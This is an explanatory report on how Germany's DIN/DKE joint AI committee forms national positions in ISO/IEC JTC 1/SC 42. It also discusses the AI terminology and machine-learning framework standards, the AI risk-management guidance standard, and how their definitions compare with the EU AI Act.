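# The DIN/DKE joint committee on artificial intelligence as Germany's mirror of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

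## How Germany forms and delivers its position on international AI standards

The DIN/DKE joint committee on artificial intelligence is where German companies, researchers, public authorities and other interested parties agree on Germany's position on international AI standards. These standards are voluntary technical documents that, for example, define terms or give guidance on managing the risks of an AI system. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, write them through committees of national members. The two organizations work together on information technology in Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), whose AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, started work in 2018.

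Countries join SC 42 as participating members (P-members), which each have one vote and must use it, or as observing members (O-members), which receive the papers and may comment. Germany is a P-member and prepares its position through a mirror committee, a national committee that follows an international one, agrees the national position and sends people to it. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, names the joint committee as the mirror of SC 42 on its *Artificial intelligence* page. The joint committee also mirrors CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards.

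DIN publishes the names of the committee's officers and its meeting dates, but Germany's comments on drafts are mostly not public, so anyone who wants to know how they affected the wording of a standard usually has to infer it.

### DIN's mandate

DIN is a private non-profit association whose authority to speak for Germany rests on a 1975 contract with the Federal Republic. Gabler (2019), writing as DIN's head of government relations, sets out the contract's main terms in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*. The state recognises DIN as the national standards organisation and as Germany's representative in non-governmental international standards bodies. In return, DIN gives priority to projects in the public interest and undertakes to run fair procedures so that less powerful parties can also take part.

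DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies, represents Germany in IEC. It belongs to both DIN and VDE, the electrical engineers' association that employs its staff. SC 42 is part of both ISO and IEC, so DIN and DKE each have a claim to represent Germany there. Under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for technical work, each country has one vote and may send one delegation, and one of its two national bodies handles papers, comments and voting (ISO/IEC, 2026). For Germany, that body in SC 42 is DIN. A joint committee lets the electrical side help decide how DIN votes.

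### From 27 experts to more than 100

DIN founded the committee in January 2018, three months before SC 42 first met. Sehnert (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence at DIN e.V*, counted 27 experts that June, most of whom she described as new. A year later Gabler counted 36 active experts and said a national committee normally has fewer than 21. DIN and DKE made it a joint committee in 2021, and by November 2022 it had more than 100 experts, according to Höhndorf (2023), in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene*. That appears to be the latest public figure. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of DIN's standards committee for information technology (NIA), thanks more than 900 people across the NIA but gives no headcount for AI.

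Because a hundred people cannot go through a draft line by line, the joint committee has set up national subgroups (Arbeitskreise, or AK). The first, set up in March 2022, covered AI quality and test methods, and DIN now lists it as dormant on its page *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren*. Four more followed in 2024 because there were so many projects and members' interests had spread so widely. The subgroups now discuss every project, while the joint committee prepares the European and international plenary meetings and discusses general standards policy. In 2025 the joint committee met eight times, seven of them online, and the subgroups met 35 times in total.

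| Subgroup | Leader at the end of 2025 | Main SC 42 groups it mirrors | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 Foundational standards and conformity | Wei Wei | WG 1 (foundational standards), JWG 6 (conformity assessment) | 11 |
| 03 Data | Martin Saerbeck | WG 2 (data) | 8 |
| 04 Trustworthiness | Lukas Höhndorf | WG 3 (trustworthiness), JWG 2 (testing) | 9 |
| 05 Applications | Stefan Arntzen, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug | WG 4 (use cases), WG 5 (computational approaches) | 7 |

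A WG is a working group, which drafts standards, and a JWG is a working group that SC 42 shares with another committee. Peter Deussen chairs the joint committee, with Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei as deputies. Deussen also chairs DIN's committee on cloud computing and distributed platforms. Tarek Besold was still chair of the joint committee in May 2023.

Other German committees handle some of the AI work. A medical committee mirrors the joint group on health informatics, a DKE group mirrors the one on functional safety, and a language committee mirrors the one on natural language processing. For joint groups, ISO/IEC ask each country to consult all the mirror committees concerned and agree on one position. People who may never attend the AI committee therefore help form the German position on, for example, a safety text.

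### What happens to a draft

ISO/IEC 42003, for example, is intended to give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation. The project began in WG 1 in March 2025, and DIN assigned it to subgroup 02, according to DIN's project entry, *Information technology*.

Before a project of this kind starts, the P-members vote on a proposal, normally over twelve weeks. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must name experts to do the work. A "no" without a stated reason does not count. At this stage the German committee has to decide whether it wants the standard and whether any German experts have time to work on it.

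The working group then writes a working draft. Once its experts agree on the text, it goes to the member countries as a committee draft for at least eight weeks, which is the main stage for national comments. In Germany, members of the subgroup comment on the draft, and the subgroup tries to agree on which comments to submit as Germany's. ISO/IEC encourage a country to abstain in the ballot if it has no national consensus or nobody who knows the subject.

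The SC 42 secretariat collects comments from all countries, and the committee must respond to each one. The committee's chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A country that remains opposed has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but it has no veto.

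Two votes can follow. At the enquiry stage, all national members of ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42, have twelve weeks to vote and comment on the draft. If it passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, a revised version normally goes to a final six-week vote, after which nobody may alter its technical content. Comments submitted with the final vote are held for the next revision. German objections therefore have much more effect early on than at the final vote.

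SC 42 also holds plenary meetings. Höhndorf puts the number of international and European plenaries at two or three a year. DIN names the delegation and its head, and the delegation argues the position that the mirror committee has worked out, then reports back on the outcome. Delegates probably argue little about the wording of drafts, since ballots run by correspondence and ISO/IEC forbid formal discussion of a text in official meetings while it is out for ballot or committee comment. Plenaries deal more with the programme and organisation of the work. At SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, the delegates passed 14 resolutions, taking over the existing work on big data, adding societal concerns to the programme and setting the committee's structure.

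If a P-member misses an enquiry or final ballot and does not answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks, it drops to observer status. Abstaining is enough to avoid this.

The stages and periods above come from the 2026 edition of the Directives. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, wrote that this edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplement for JTC 1 on the same date. SC 42's standards from before then followed the procedures in earlier editions.

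### Counting the votes

In both the enquiry and the final ballot, a draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

"All votes" includes votes from countries that are not P-members. The count excludes abstentions and "no" votes submitted without technical comments.

If only P-members vote and there are 30 of them, a draft with 22 votes in favour and 8 against fails. Its 73.3% support is above two thirds, but 26.7% of the votes are negative, which exceeds the one-quarter limit. With 23 in favour and 7 against, the negative share is 23.3% and the draft passes. When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the stricter condition, so a draft in effect needs three quarters in favour.

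In the 22–8 case, the draft would pass if two observing countries also voted in favour, because 8 of 32 votes, exactly a quarter, would be negative. Even without them, it would pass if one of the eight opponents gave no technical reasons, because that vote would not count and 7 of 29 is 24.1%. The two-thirds condition matters when votes from other countries keep the negative share low despite a split among the P-members. If the P-members divide 19 to 11 and fifteen other countries all vote "yes", only 24.4% of all votes are negative, but the draft fails because P-member support is 63.3%.

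Germany's vote can therefore change the result only when a ballot is close. Höhndorf listed 36 P-members in 2023. If all of them voted and nobody else did, a draft would still pass with nine negative votes, so Germany would need nine allies to block it. Germany has more influence through the comments it submits with its vote, because ISO/IEC rules oblige the committee to make every attempt to resolve negative votes. The rules also forbid a "yes" vote that is conditional on changes to the text, so a country that finds a draft unacceptable without a certain change is supposed to vote "no" and give its technical reasons.

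### Why delegates are bound and experts are not

A delegate to a plenary speaks for Germany and should present the position the mirror committee has agreed beforehand, because the country has only one voice there. Experts whom DIN appoints to international working groups, however, act in a personal capacity under the Directives. They do not represent the country that appointed them, though ISO/IEC recommend that they keep it closely informed.

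This is practical because a working group has to find a text that people from many countries can agree on, and it would make little progress if each of them had to consult colleagues at home about every sentence. Sehnert notes that experts have "considerably more negotiating room in technical questions". The drawback is that their agreement binds only themselves.

Germany can therefore reject a draft that Germans helped to write. For example, subgroup 04 might want a trustworthiness standard to require a certain test, while the German expert in WG 3 accepts a mere recommendation because the working group will go no further. When the compromise draft comes back for the enquiry vote, subgroup 04 finds it too weak and DIN votes "no", although nobody has broken a rule. Sehnert warns that this can happen when the experts and the mirror committee work badly together, and says that experts need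 to know about it.

To bring experts closer to the national position, Sehnert recommends that the mirror committee choose people who can identify with it, involve them in preparing it, and make sure they understand the planned tactics. Höhndorf, too, says the opinions experts bring to working groups are mostly worked out nationally. DIN lets experts take part internationally only if they work actively in the German mirror committee. Nobody can instruct a German expert how to negotiate, but DIN has usually picked someone who already agrees with the committee. Experts sent by a liaison organisation, such as an international industry association, are less closely tied to the German position. Sehnert advises inviting them to the German meetings as guests, partly to lower the risk that DIN later rejects the draft.

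Editors and convenors have a stricter duty of neutrality. An editor maintains the draft of one standard and works agreed comments into it, following the group's instructions. A convenor leads a working group. The Directives require both to act "in a purely international capacity" and to set aside any national position. SC 42 appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, and the convenor's own country only confirms the appointment. Editors and convenors see the text early and know the arguments well, which gives them some advantage. But when a German holds either post, as with the editor of SC 42's terminology standard in 2018, that does not show that a German position prevailed.

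### German seats and posts in SC 42

The fullest public count of Germans in SC 42 is from May 2019. Gabler calls them all delegates, although those in the working groups were experts in the sense just described.

| SC 42 group in 2019 | Subject | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Artificial intelligence (the subcommittee itself) | 12 |
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | 17 |
| WG 2 | Big data | 5 |
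| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | 10 |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | 7 |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics | 11 (provisional) |
| SG 1 | Study group on computational approaches | 11 |
| JWG 1 | Governance implications of AI | 9 |
| AHG 1 | Ad hoc group on dissemination and outreach | 5 |
| AHG 2 | Ad hoc group on liaison with SC 38 (cloud computing) | not yet settled |
| AHG 3 | Ad hoc group on intelligent systems engineering | not yet settled |

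The seats add up to 87, but the German committee had only 36 active members, so many people must have held several. German interest was greatest in WG 1, where SC 42 was then settling its vocabulary, and low in big data. DIN has published no comparable table for later years. Its list for the end of 2025 still includes the five working groups, but not SG 1, JWG 1 or the three ad hoc groups of 2019. It also includes new joint groups on testing, health, functional safety, language and conformity assessment. A separate DIN page, *Joint Working Group ISO/IEC JTC1/SC 42*, lists another joint group, with ISO's committee for financial services, and gives subgroup 05 as its mirror.

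Germans have convened two of SC 42's groups. The first, JWG 1, dealt with what AI means for the governance of organisations and had a German convenor in 2019. Its standard, ISO/IEC 38507, came out in 2022, and the group no longer appears in Höhndorf's chart of May 2023. By then a German was convenor of AHG 4, an ad hoc group for liaison with SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for IT security. That choice made sense, since DIN has run the secretariat of SC 27 since 1990. AHG 4 still exists. DIN's *Liaison with SC 27* lists the joint committee as its mirror, while the annual report lists subgroup 05, and neither page names a convenor.

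Germany has had many participants in SC 42 but rather few in leading posts. The five main working groups had convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China in both 2019 and 2023, and the American National Standards Institute holds the SC 42 secretariat. Germany's leading posts in AI standards were at the European level. DKE and the French standards body AFNOR jointly convened the European focus group on AI in 2019, and a German, Sebastian Hallensleben, chaired JTC 21 in 2023.

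### Industry's weight and the cost of a seat

One could object that this process produces German industry's position and presents it as Germany's. DIN's own figures lend the objection some support. By April 2024, DIN had recruited 247 AI specialists while carrying out the German Standardization Roadmap on AI. Its *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) groups them by type of organisation.

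| Organisation | Specialists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large corporations | 85 | 34% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 46 | 19% |
| Universities | 36 | 15% |
| Research institutes | 24 | 10% |
| Public authorities | 20 | 8% |
| Associations | 19 | 8% |
| Foundations and non-profit organisations | 17 | 7% |

Companies supplied 131 of the 247 people (53%), not counting trade associations. These figures do not describe the joint committee, because only 63 of the 247 joined standards committees of any kind. The other 184 joined less formal groups, such as user circles and the workshops that write DIN's fast-track specifications. DIN does not break down the 63, so industry's share among them may have been higher or lower than in the whole group.

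The 1975 contract weighs against the objection because it includes a duty to keep participation open to weaker parties. DIN's rules make this duty more specific. Anyone may apply to join, newcomers can first attend a meeting or two as guests, and each committee must balance its members' interests. In 2019 the AI committee included people from occupational safety, consumer protection, research and public administration as well as business. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, advocates for workers' interests and has a place in the government's strategy forum for standardization. KAN's *Jahresbericht 2024* includes AI among the commission's subjects.

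Taking part in the joint committee requires both money and time. A seat costs EUR 1,350 plus 7% VAT in 2026, and DIN charges by the seat, subgroups included. Taken literally, a firm with one person in the joint committee and two subgroups would owe EUR 4,050 before tax. The real bill may be lower, because DIN's *NIA Aktuell* (2024) announced a new pricing model, FINA25, for January 2025 that was meant to make it easier to work in several committees at once. Public authorities, professors and public research institutes pay nothing, but DIN mentions no such exemption for non-profit groups. Even a free seat takes staff time. Subgroup 02 alone met eleven times in 2025, on top of any international meetings. A large company can assign somebody to that as part of the job, which a consumer group with three employees probably cannot. I expect the imbalance to show more in who has read the draft than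 in who may speak. DIN's funding makes this harder to fix. DIN describes standardization as a task that German industry governs for itself, but it lives mainly from selling standards, other publications and services, and industry's direct contributions cover only about a fifth of the cost of standards work, according to the same issue of *NIA Aktuell*.

FINA25 did not close the funding gap. In 2025 the NIA's steering committee considered giving up the secretariat of the European committee for cybersecurity, which DIN had held since 2017. It found more money only after taking the problem to the national strategy forum. The AI committee does not hold the SC 42 secretariat, but it still depends on DIN's staff and its members' time. For 2026, the NIA plans a broad review of how its office works and new spending priorities.

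## ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053: shared vocabulary and a framework for machine learning

In 2019, WG 1 had more German experts than any other group and was writing two standards that later AI standards rely on. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the field's terms and basic concepts. ISO/IEC 23053 provides a common way to describe systems that use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

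Both standards came out in the summer of 2022. They set no requirements for companies, so nobody can be certified against them, but other standards use their terms. ISO/IEC 42001, which companies can be certified against, relies on 22989 for its vocabulary, so a poor definition in 22989 can also cause problems for companies and auditors using 42001.

### What counts as an AI system

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Because the definition does not mention learning, it also covers expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge supplied by human specialists.

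Suppose a camera in a factory photographs each metal bracket on a conveyor, and a program labels the bracket good or faulty. The camera and program together are an AI system, because people set the objective (remove faulty brackets) and the system produces an output for each bracket. In 22989, the label "faulty" is a prediction, even though it isn't about the future. Choosing to reject the bracket is a decision, and pushing it into a bin is an action.

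22989 also grades systems by how much they do without people, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Level | Name in 22989 | The bracket line at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | A worker inspects and sorts every bracket |
| 1 | Assistance | A screen marks possible scratches, and a worker decides |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system grades each bracket, while a worker controls the sorting |
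| 3 | Conditional automation | The system sorts, and a worker stands by to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system sorts some types of bracket alone, and workers handle the rest |
| 5 | Full automation | The system sorts all brackets alone |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goal or field of use without oversight |

Autonomy has a much narrower meaning in ISO/IEC 22989 than in everyday speech. A seller might call a camera "autonomous" if it sorts brackets unattended all night, but under the standard it is only fully automated, because it cannot change its own task.

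### Roles in the factory

ISO/IEC 22989 groups the people and organisations around an AI system into six roles. The firm that designs and trains the bracket system is an AI producer. If it sells the system, it is also an AI provider. The factory is the AI customer, and the workers on the line are the system's users.

AI partners supply services to the others. They could include a company that provides labelled photographs, an engineering firm that connects the camera to the conveyor, and a laboratory that tests the result. An AI subject is anyone the system affects, such as a worker whose bonus depends on the number of rejected brackets. The last group is relevant authorities, such as the occupational safety inspectorate.

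The roles depend on what somebody does. If the factory later retrains the model on its own photographs, it becomes a producer too, and it may need skills and records that it did not need as a customer.

### From photographs to a working model

ISO/IEC 23053, whose British edition is BSI's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2023), divides a machine-learning system into a task, a model, data and tools. The task here is classification, because each bracket belongs in one of two classes. The model turns a photograph into a label. The tools include methods for preparing data, learning algorithms, methods for optimising them, and metrics for judging the result.

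The framework then describes a pipeline of six steps. In data acquisition, the producer collects, say, 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show faulty brackets. In data preparation, the producer resizes them to the same dimensions and an inspector labels each one. ISO/IEC 22989 calls these labels the ground truth but notes that they may not match reality, for example if the inspector misses a hairline crack.

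During modelling, an algorithm fits the model to 8,000 of the photographs, and the developers use another 1,000, the validation data, to choose between versions. They use the last 1,000, the test data, in the fourth step, verification and validation. Under 22989, the test data must not overlap with the rest.

If 50 of the 1,000 test photographs show faulty brackets, and the model finds 46 of them but wrongly rejects 19 good brackets, it is right in 977 cases (97.7%). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that passed every bracket would score 95%. It matters more to the factory that 4 of the 50 faulty brackets got through (8%) and that 19 of the 65 rejected brackets were good (29%).

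The fifth step, model deployment, puts the model on a computer beside the conveyor. In the sixth, operation, the model processes new photographs, which 22989 calls production data. If the factory switches to a darker steel, the model may no longer generalise, meaning it makes too many mistakes on images unlike those it was trained on. The producer then has to go back and collect photographs of the darker steel.

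The pipeline covers making and running a model, while the life cycle in 22989 covers the whole system. Peter Deussen, now chair of the joint committee, set out the life cycle's stages in a talk, *Overview & major standardization achievements of the International Standardization Committee* (Deussen, 2022). It starts with inception, when the organisation sets objectives and requirements and assesses risks. At this stage, someone at the factory has to decide how deep a scratch makes a bracket faulty. Design and development follow, which include the first three pipeline steps, and then verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Continuous validation applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. In re-evaluation, the organisation checks the results against its objectives and may refine them, and at retirement it disposes of the data and the model.

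### Four years of drafting

SC 42 had both projects under way within months of its first meeting. Sehnert's slides from the summer of 2018 list a German editor for 22989 and a British one for 23053, without naming either.

The definition of AI was the hardest to agree on. Deussen describes it as the result of four years of discussion, "highly controversial and disputed up to the last minute". The members could not agree on a definition of AI as a property or capability of a system, so they settled for defining it as a discipline, the research and development of AI systems, and defined "AI system" separately. His slides do not show which countries took which side. After publication, SC 42 set up a group to correct editorial defects in 22989.

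The German editor was Wei Wei of IBM Europe. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists him as editor in May 2022, shortly before publication, and also as a vice-chair of DIN's AI committee. SC 42 re-appointed him in October 2024 to edit the first amendment, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The two records are almost two and a half years apart. He may well have been the unnamed German editor of 2018, which would extend his involvement to more than six years.

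At the same plenary, SC 42 re-appointed Milan Patel of Microsoft to edit the first amendment to 23053. Patel, whom the 2022 workshop programme lists as chair of the British AI committee, had presented the two standards with Wei at that workshop and probably also edited the 2022 text of 23053.

Both editors worked for American companies, IBM and Microsoft. The companies may not have influenced the wording, but the "German editor" was an IBM employee who also held office at DIN, so we can infer little from that label about what German manufacturers or public authorities wanted from the text.

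Neither Deussen's slides nor the plenary resolutions give Germany's votes, comments or proposals on the 2022 texts. They name no German contributor to 23053, so any specific claim about Germany's influence on that standard would be a guess.

The resolutions do show some German positions, because SC 42 records which countries object or abstain. In October 2024 Germany objected to two proposed projects, one on the quality of data produced by generative AI. No country objected to keeping Wei and Patel as editors, or to having WG 1's experts review 22989 well before its systematic review in 2027. Germany therefore accepted a British editor for the changes to 23053, but the vote did not cover the text itself.

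### From international text to German standard

ISO/IEC 22989 became a German standard by way of Europe, and Germany does not adopt ISO/IEC standards automatically. The Vienna Agreement governs cooperation between ISO and CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and the Frankfurt Agreement governs cooperation between IEC and CENELEC, CEN's electrotechnical counterpart. Under both agreements, the European side can adopt a finished international standard, or the two sides can vote on a draft in parallel.

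JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, so in principle either agreement could apply. Deussen reported in November 2022 that SC 42 and JTC 21 would use the Vienna Agreement and that JTC 21 was about to adopt 22989 and 23053.

That same month, DIN opened a project for 22989 under the joint committee, and it published a draft in German and English in April 2023. CEN approved the international text without modification on 26 June 2023 as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. DIN and its counterparts in 33 other countries then had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The German edition is called DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989 because DIN adopted the European version of the ISO/IEC standard.

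These rules leave the joint committee little room to change definitions. It can comment on the European draft and help decide Germany's vote, but once CEN has approved the text, DIN has to adopt it even if Germany voted against it. DIN may add a national foreword that explains the text, but it cannot drop or replace a definition. To do that, it has to persuade WG 1 to amend the international standard or JTC 21 to depart from it.

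German experts still have real choices to make in translation. Britain needed no translation; BSI had published 23053 as a British standard in August 2022 and only renumbered it in July 2023. But German is one of CEN's three official languages, so the German text is itself an official version of the European standard, and Austria and Switzerland can use it too.

The German text of the EU AI Act uses *Anbieter* for "provider" and attaches extensive legal duties to that role. In 22989, an AI provider is any organisation that offers products or services using AI. If translators use *Anbieter* for both, German readers may assume that the standard and the law mean the same thing, but a different word makes the standard harder to use alongside the law.

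### The AI Act's different definition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under this definition, the system may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

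The most important difference is the word "infers". A simpler bracket line might use a program that measures each bracket and rejects any whose width lies outside limits set by an engineer. The program fits the wording of 22989 because it is an engineered system that makes decisions for a human-defined objective. It probably falls outside the Act, whose recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

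The Act is wider in another respect because it covers implicit objectives, while 22989 mentions only human-defined ones. For example, a model trained on old inspection records might learn to reject items for a harmless discolouration that one strict inspector disliked, even though nobody set that objective.

The two texts also use "autonomy" differently. In the Act, it means some independence from human involvement, which is roughly what 22989 calls automation. Under the 22989 definition, hardly any product now on sale would have autonomy.

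The gap is partly due to timing. Deussen says that the drafters intended to align 22989 with the OECD and EU definitions, as far as these were available. Like 22989, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act referred to human-defined objectives, and it listed almost the same outputs. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, more than a year after 22989 came out, and the EU's legislators followed the new version.

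A manufacturer therefore has to use the Act's definition of "AI system", not the one in DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989, to find out whether the Act applies to a product. The difference also creates work for JTC 21, because a standard meant to help companies comply with the Act has to use the legal definition too. Otherwise, companies could follow the standard and still misjudge which of their products the law covers.

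### Amendments

The 2022 edition of 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT and has no entry for large language models. Amendment 1 is meant to fill the gap. DIN began work on the German and European version in May 2024 and assigned it to subgroup 02. In August 2025 DIN issued the draft in German and English, and the members of ISO and CEN voted on it in parallel from 25 August to 17 November.

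The draft that DIN and its counterparts voted on adds terms such as "foundation model", "prompt" and "large language model", as well as self-supervised learning, which 23053 has covered since 2022. It also describes AI alignment, the effort to make the use and results of AI systems fit human values and expectations. The draft does not change the definition of an AI system, which still differs from the one in the AI Act.

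Some of the new definitions are open to criticism. The draft defines a token as a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful", although the tokens in language models are often fragments of words that mean nothing by themselves. Subgroup 02 could have raised this in Germany's comments, but DIN's project entry includes neither the comments nor the vote.

By May 2026, voting had closed on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, but the amendment had not advanced further. Publication is expected in March 2027. The generative AI amendment to 23053 went to a vote on the same days and is also expected in March 2027.

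Further amendments to both standards are at an early stage. DIN gives 26 October 2025 as the start date for Amendment 2 to 22989 and assigns it to subgroup 02, but does not describe its content. In December, DIN opened a project for the European and German version, also under subgroup 02. ISO registered a second amendment to 23053 on 27 October, but in June 2026 it had still not reached the committee draft stage.

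## ISO/IEC 23894: guidance on managing AI risk

ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023 and gives organisations guidance on managing the risks of AI that they develop, sell or use. Its editor was Peter Deussen, who now chairs the joint committee, and it is the best documented case of a German leading the work on an SC 42 standard. Deussen (2022) described the standard's content and the posts he held in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, while the final ballot was still running.

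### Editor and co-chair

In November 2022 Deussen was Microsoft's national standards officer for Germany and co-chair of the German mirror committee. Tarek Besold was still the committee's chair six months later, so Deussen was probably a deputy. Besides 23894, he edited ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. He was also the German convenor of AHG 4, represented SC 42 in the IT security committee SC 27, and represented JTC 21 in SC 42. These roles probably gave him a good understanding of what Germany, Europe and SC 42 each wanted from a text on AI risk.

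If the German committee had wanted ISO/IEC 23894 to recommend that companies consult their works councils, Deussen, as co-chair, could have helped write a comment proposing this. He could also have warned his colleagues if WG 3 had already rejected a similar proposal. Once DIN had submitted the comment, however, his duty of neutrality as editor would have barred him from favouring it over one from Canada or Japan.

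It is unknown whether Germany gained anything from this, because its comments on 23894 and WG 3's answers to them are not public. Deussen, like the editor of 22989, worked for an American company, which adds to the concern about industry's influence in the German process.

### What the standard adds to ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is the standard for risk management in organisations of any kind. Deussen says that ISO/IEC 23894 "adopts ISO 31000 entirely, but adds AI specific considerations", and notes that industry already accepts the older standard. A company that uses ISO 31000 to manage the risk of fires or currency losses can therefore cover AI risks without building a separate system.

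Like ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 sets out principles, a framework and a process for managing risk. The principles are general, such as involving the people concerned, using the best available information and continuing to improve. For AI, ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that organisations put more effort into finding out what those people need and expect, and consider the concerns of society.

Under the framework, senior managers commit the organisation to managing risk, assign responsibilities, provide money and staff, and check whether the arrangements work. The AI guidance adds a long list of circumstances they should understand first, from laws and contracts to the organisation's culture and data.

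The process applies to a particular system. An organisation sets the scope, context and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, monitors the results and keeps records. According to the table of contents published by DIN, three annexes cover objectives, sources of risk, and how risk management fits the life cycle of an AI system. The sources of risk that Deussen names include a high level of automation, a lack of transparency, immature technology and problems with machine learning.

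### A hiring tool, from risk source to treatment

Suppose a logistics company receives 1,000 applications a year for management jobs in its warehouses, 400 from women and 600 from men. It builds a tool, trained on its past hiring decisions, that scores each application, and its recruiters read only the top 200.

**Context and criteria.** The company decides to assess the tool together with how recruiters use it. It lists the people affected and the laws that apply, including discrimination law. Before looking at any results, it sets the criterion that it will act if women's chance of reaching the top 200 is less than 80% of men's, or the other way round. The company has to choose this figure itself.

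**Identification.** 23894 calls for identifying what is valuable to the organisation, to individuals and to society. Here these include good staff and a good reputation for the company, a fair chance of a job for applicants, and equal access to work for society. The risk comes from the training data. Managers used to reject people with gaps in their CVs, so the tool learned to mark gaps down, which hurts women who have taken parental leave. The company's one existing control, letting recruiters override a score, does little good because they never open the other 800 applications.

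**Analysis.** In a trial on last year's applications, 50 women (12.5%) and 150 men (25%) reach the top 200. At equal rates, 80 women would have reached it, 30 more than did. The difference might have an innocent cause, such as experience. To check, the developers delete the gaps from the CVs of 100 rejected women and score them again. This time 25 of them score high enough for the top 200, so the gaps clearly lower scores. The likelihood of harm is close to certainty, because the tool will do the same every year. The applicants lose a chance of work, and the company loses good candidates and may face legal claims.

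**Evaluation.** Women's chance is half that of men, well below the 80% criterion, so the company has to act.

**Treatment.** Deussen lists seven options.

| Option | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Drop the tool and read all 1,000 applications |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Use the tool for more jobs because it saves time |
| Remove the source | Retrain the tool so that it ignores career gaps |
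| Change the likelihood | Test the ranking before each hiring round and hold it back if it fails |
| Change the consequences | Let rejected applicants ask a recruiter to read their application |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance against discrimination claims |
| Retain the risk | Leave the tool as it is and record the reasons |

The company retrains the tool and tests every ranking before recruiters see it. In a new trial, 72 women (18%) and 128 men (21.3%) reach the top 200. Women are now 84% as likely as men to do so, which meets the criterion. Management accepts the remaining difference and records the decision. It keeps checking because next year's applicants may be different.

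### Competing definitions of risk

The company's choice depends on what "risk" means. Deussen compared definitions from several standards and found that they differ on three points: whether risk includes good effects as well as bad ones, whether it concerns the organisation or people outside it, and whether the definition describes outcomes or how to work out their size.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are normally those of the organisation. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The AI Act's definition is almost the same as the guide's, which Deussen quoted from the 1999 edition.

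Suppose the logistics company expects to lose one discrimination case every five years, at a cost of EUR 50,000, and retraining the tool would cost EUR 60,000. If only the company's finances count, leaving the tool alone is cheaper. Insurance would further reduce the company's financial risk but would not help applicants. Under the Guide 51 definition, the risk is the harm to the women the tool wrongly rejects, whether or not they sue, so insurance does not reduce it. The option of increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity also stops making sense, because harm to other people is not an opportunity.

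Deussen conjectured that approaches to risk management differ in scope and focus but have comparable processes. The hiring example mostly supports him, since a safety engineer would also identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risk. The approaches differ at the end, when somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable and which treatments count.

### Why guidance was not enough for the AI Act

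Deussen's slides include the warning "Guidance only!" The standard contains no requirements, and nobody can be certified against it. It covers risks to the organisation, and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. A conscientious company would still have retrained the hiring tool, since the guidance in 23894 includes considering the consequences for applicants. But a company that bought insurance instead would not have violated the standard.

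The AI Act, by contrast, obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can show they comply by following a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the European Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

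Documents that contain only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, cannot give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Turning the guidance into requirements would not have solved the problem, because the JRC also found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act protects individuals.

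Researchers have still found uses for 23894. *AI Cards* (2024) reports that 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 were insufficient for the Act, but draws on both to work out what providers should document. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes 23894 in a method for classifying systems. It also stresses that the Act itself, not any international or European standard, determines whether a system is high-risk.

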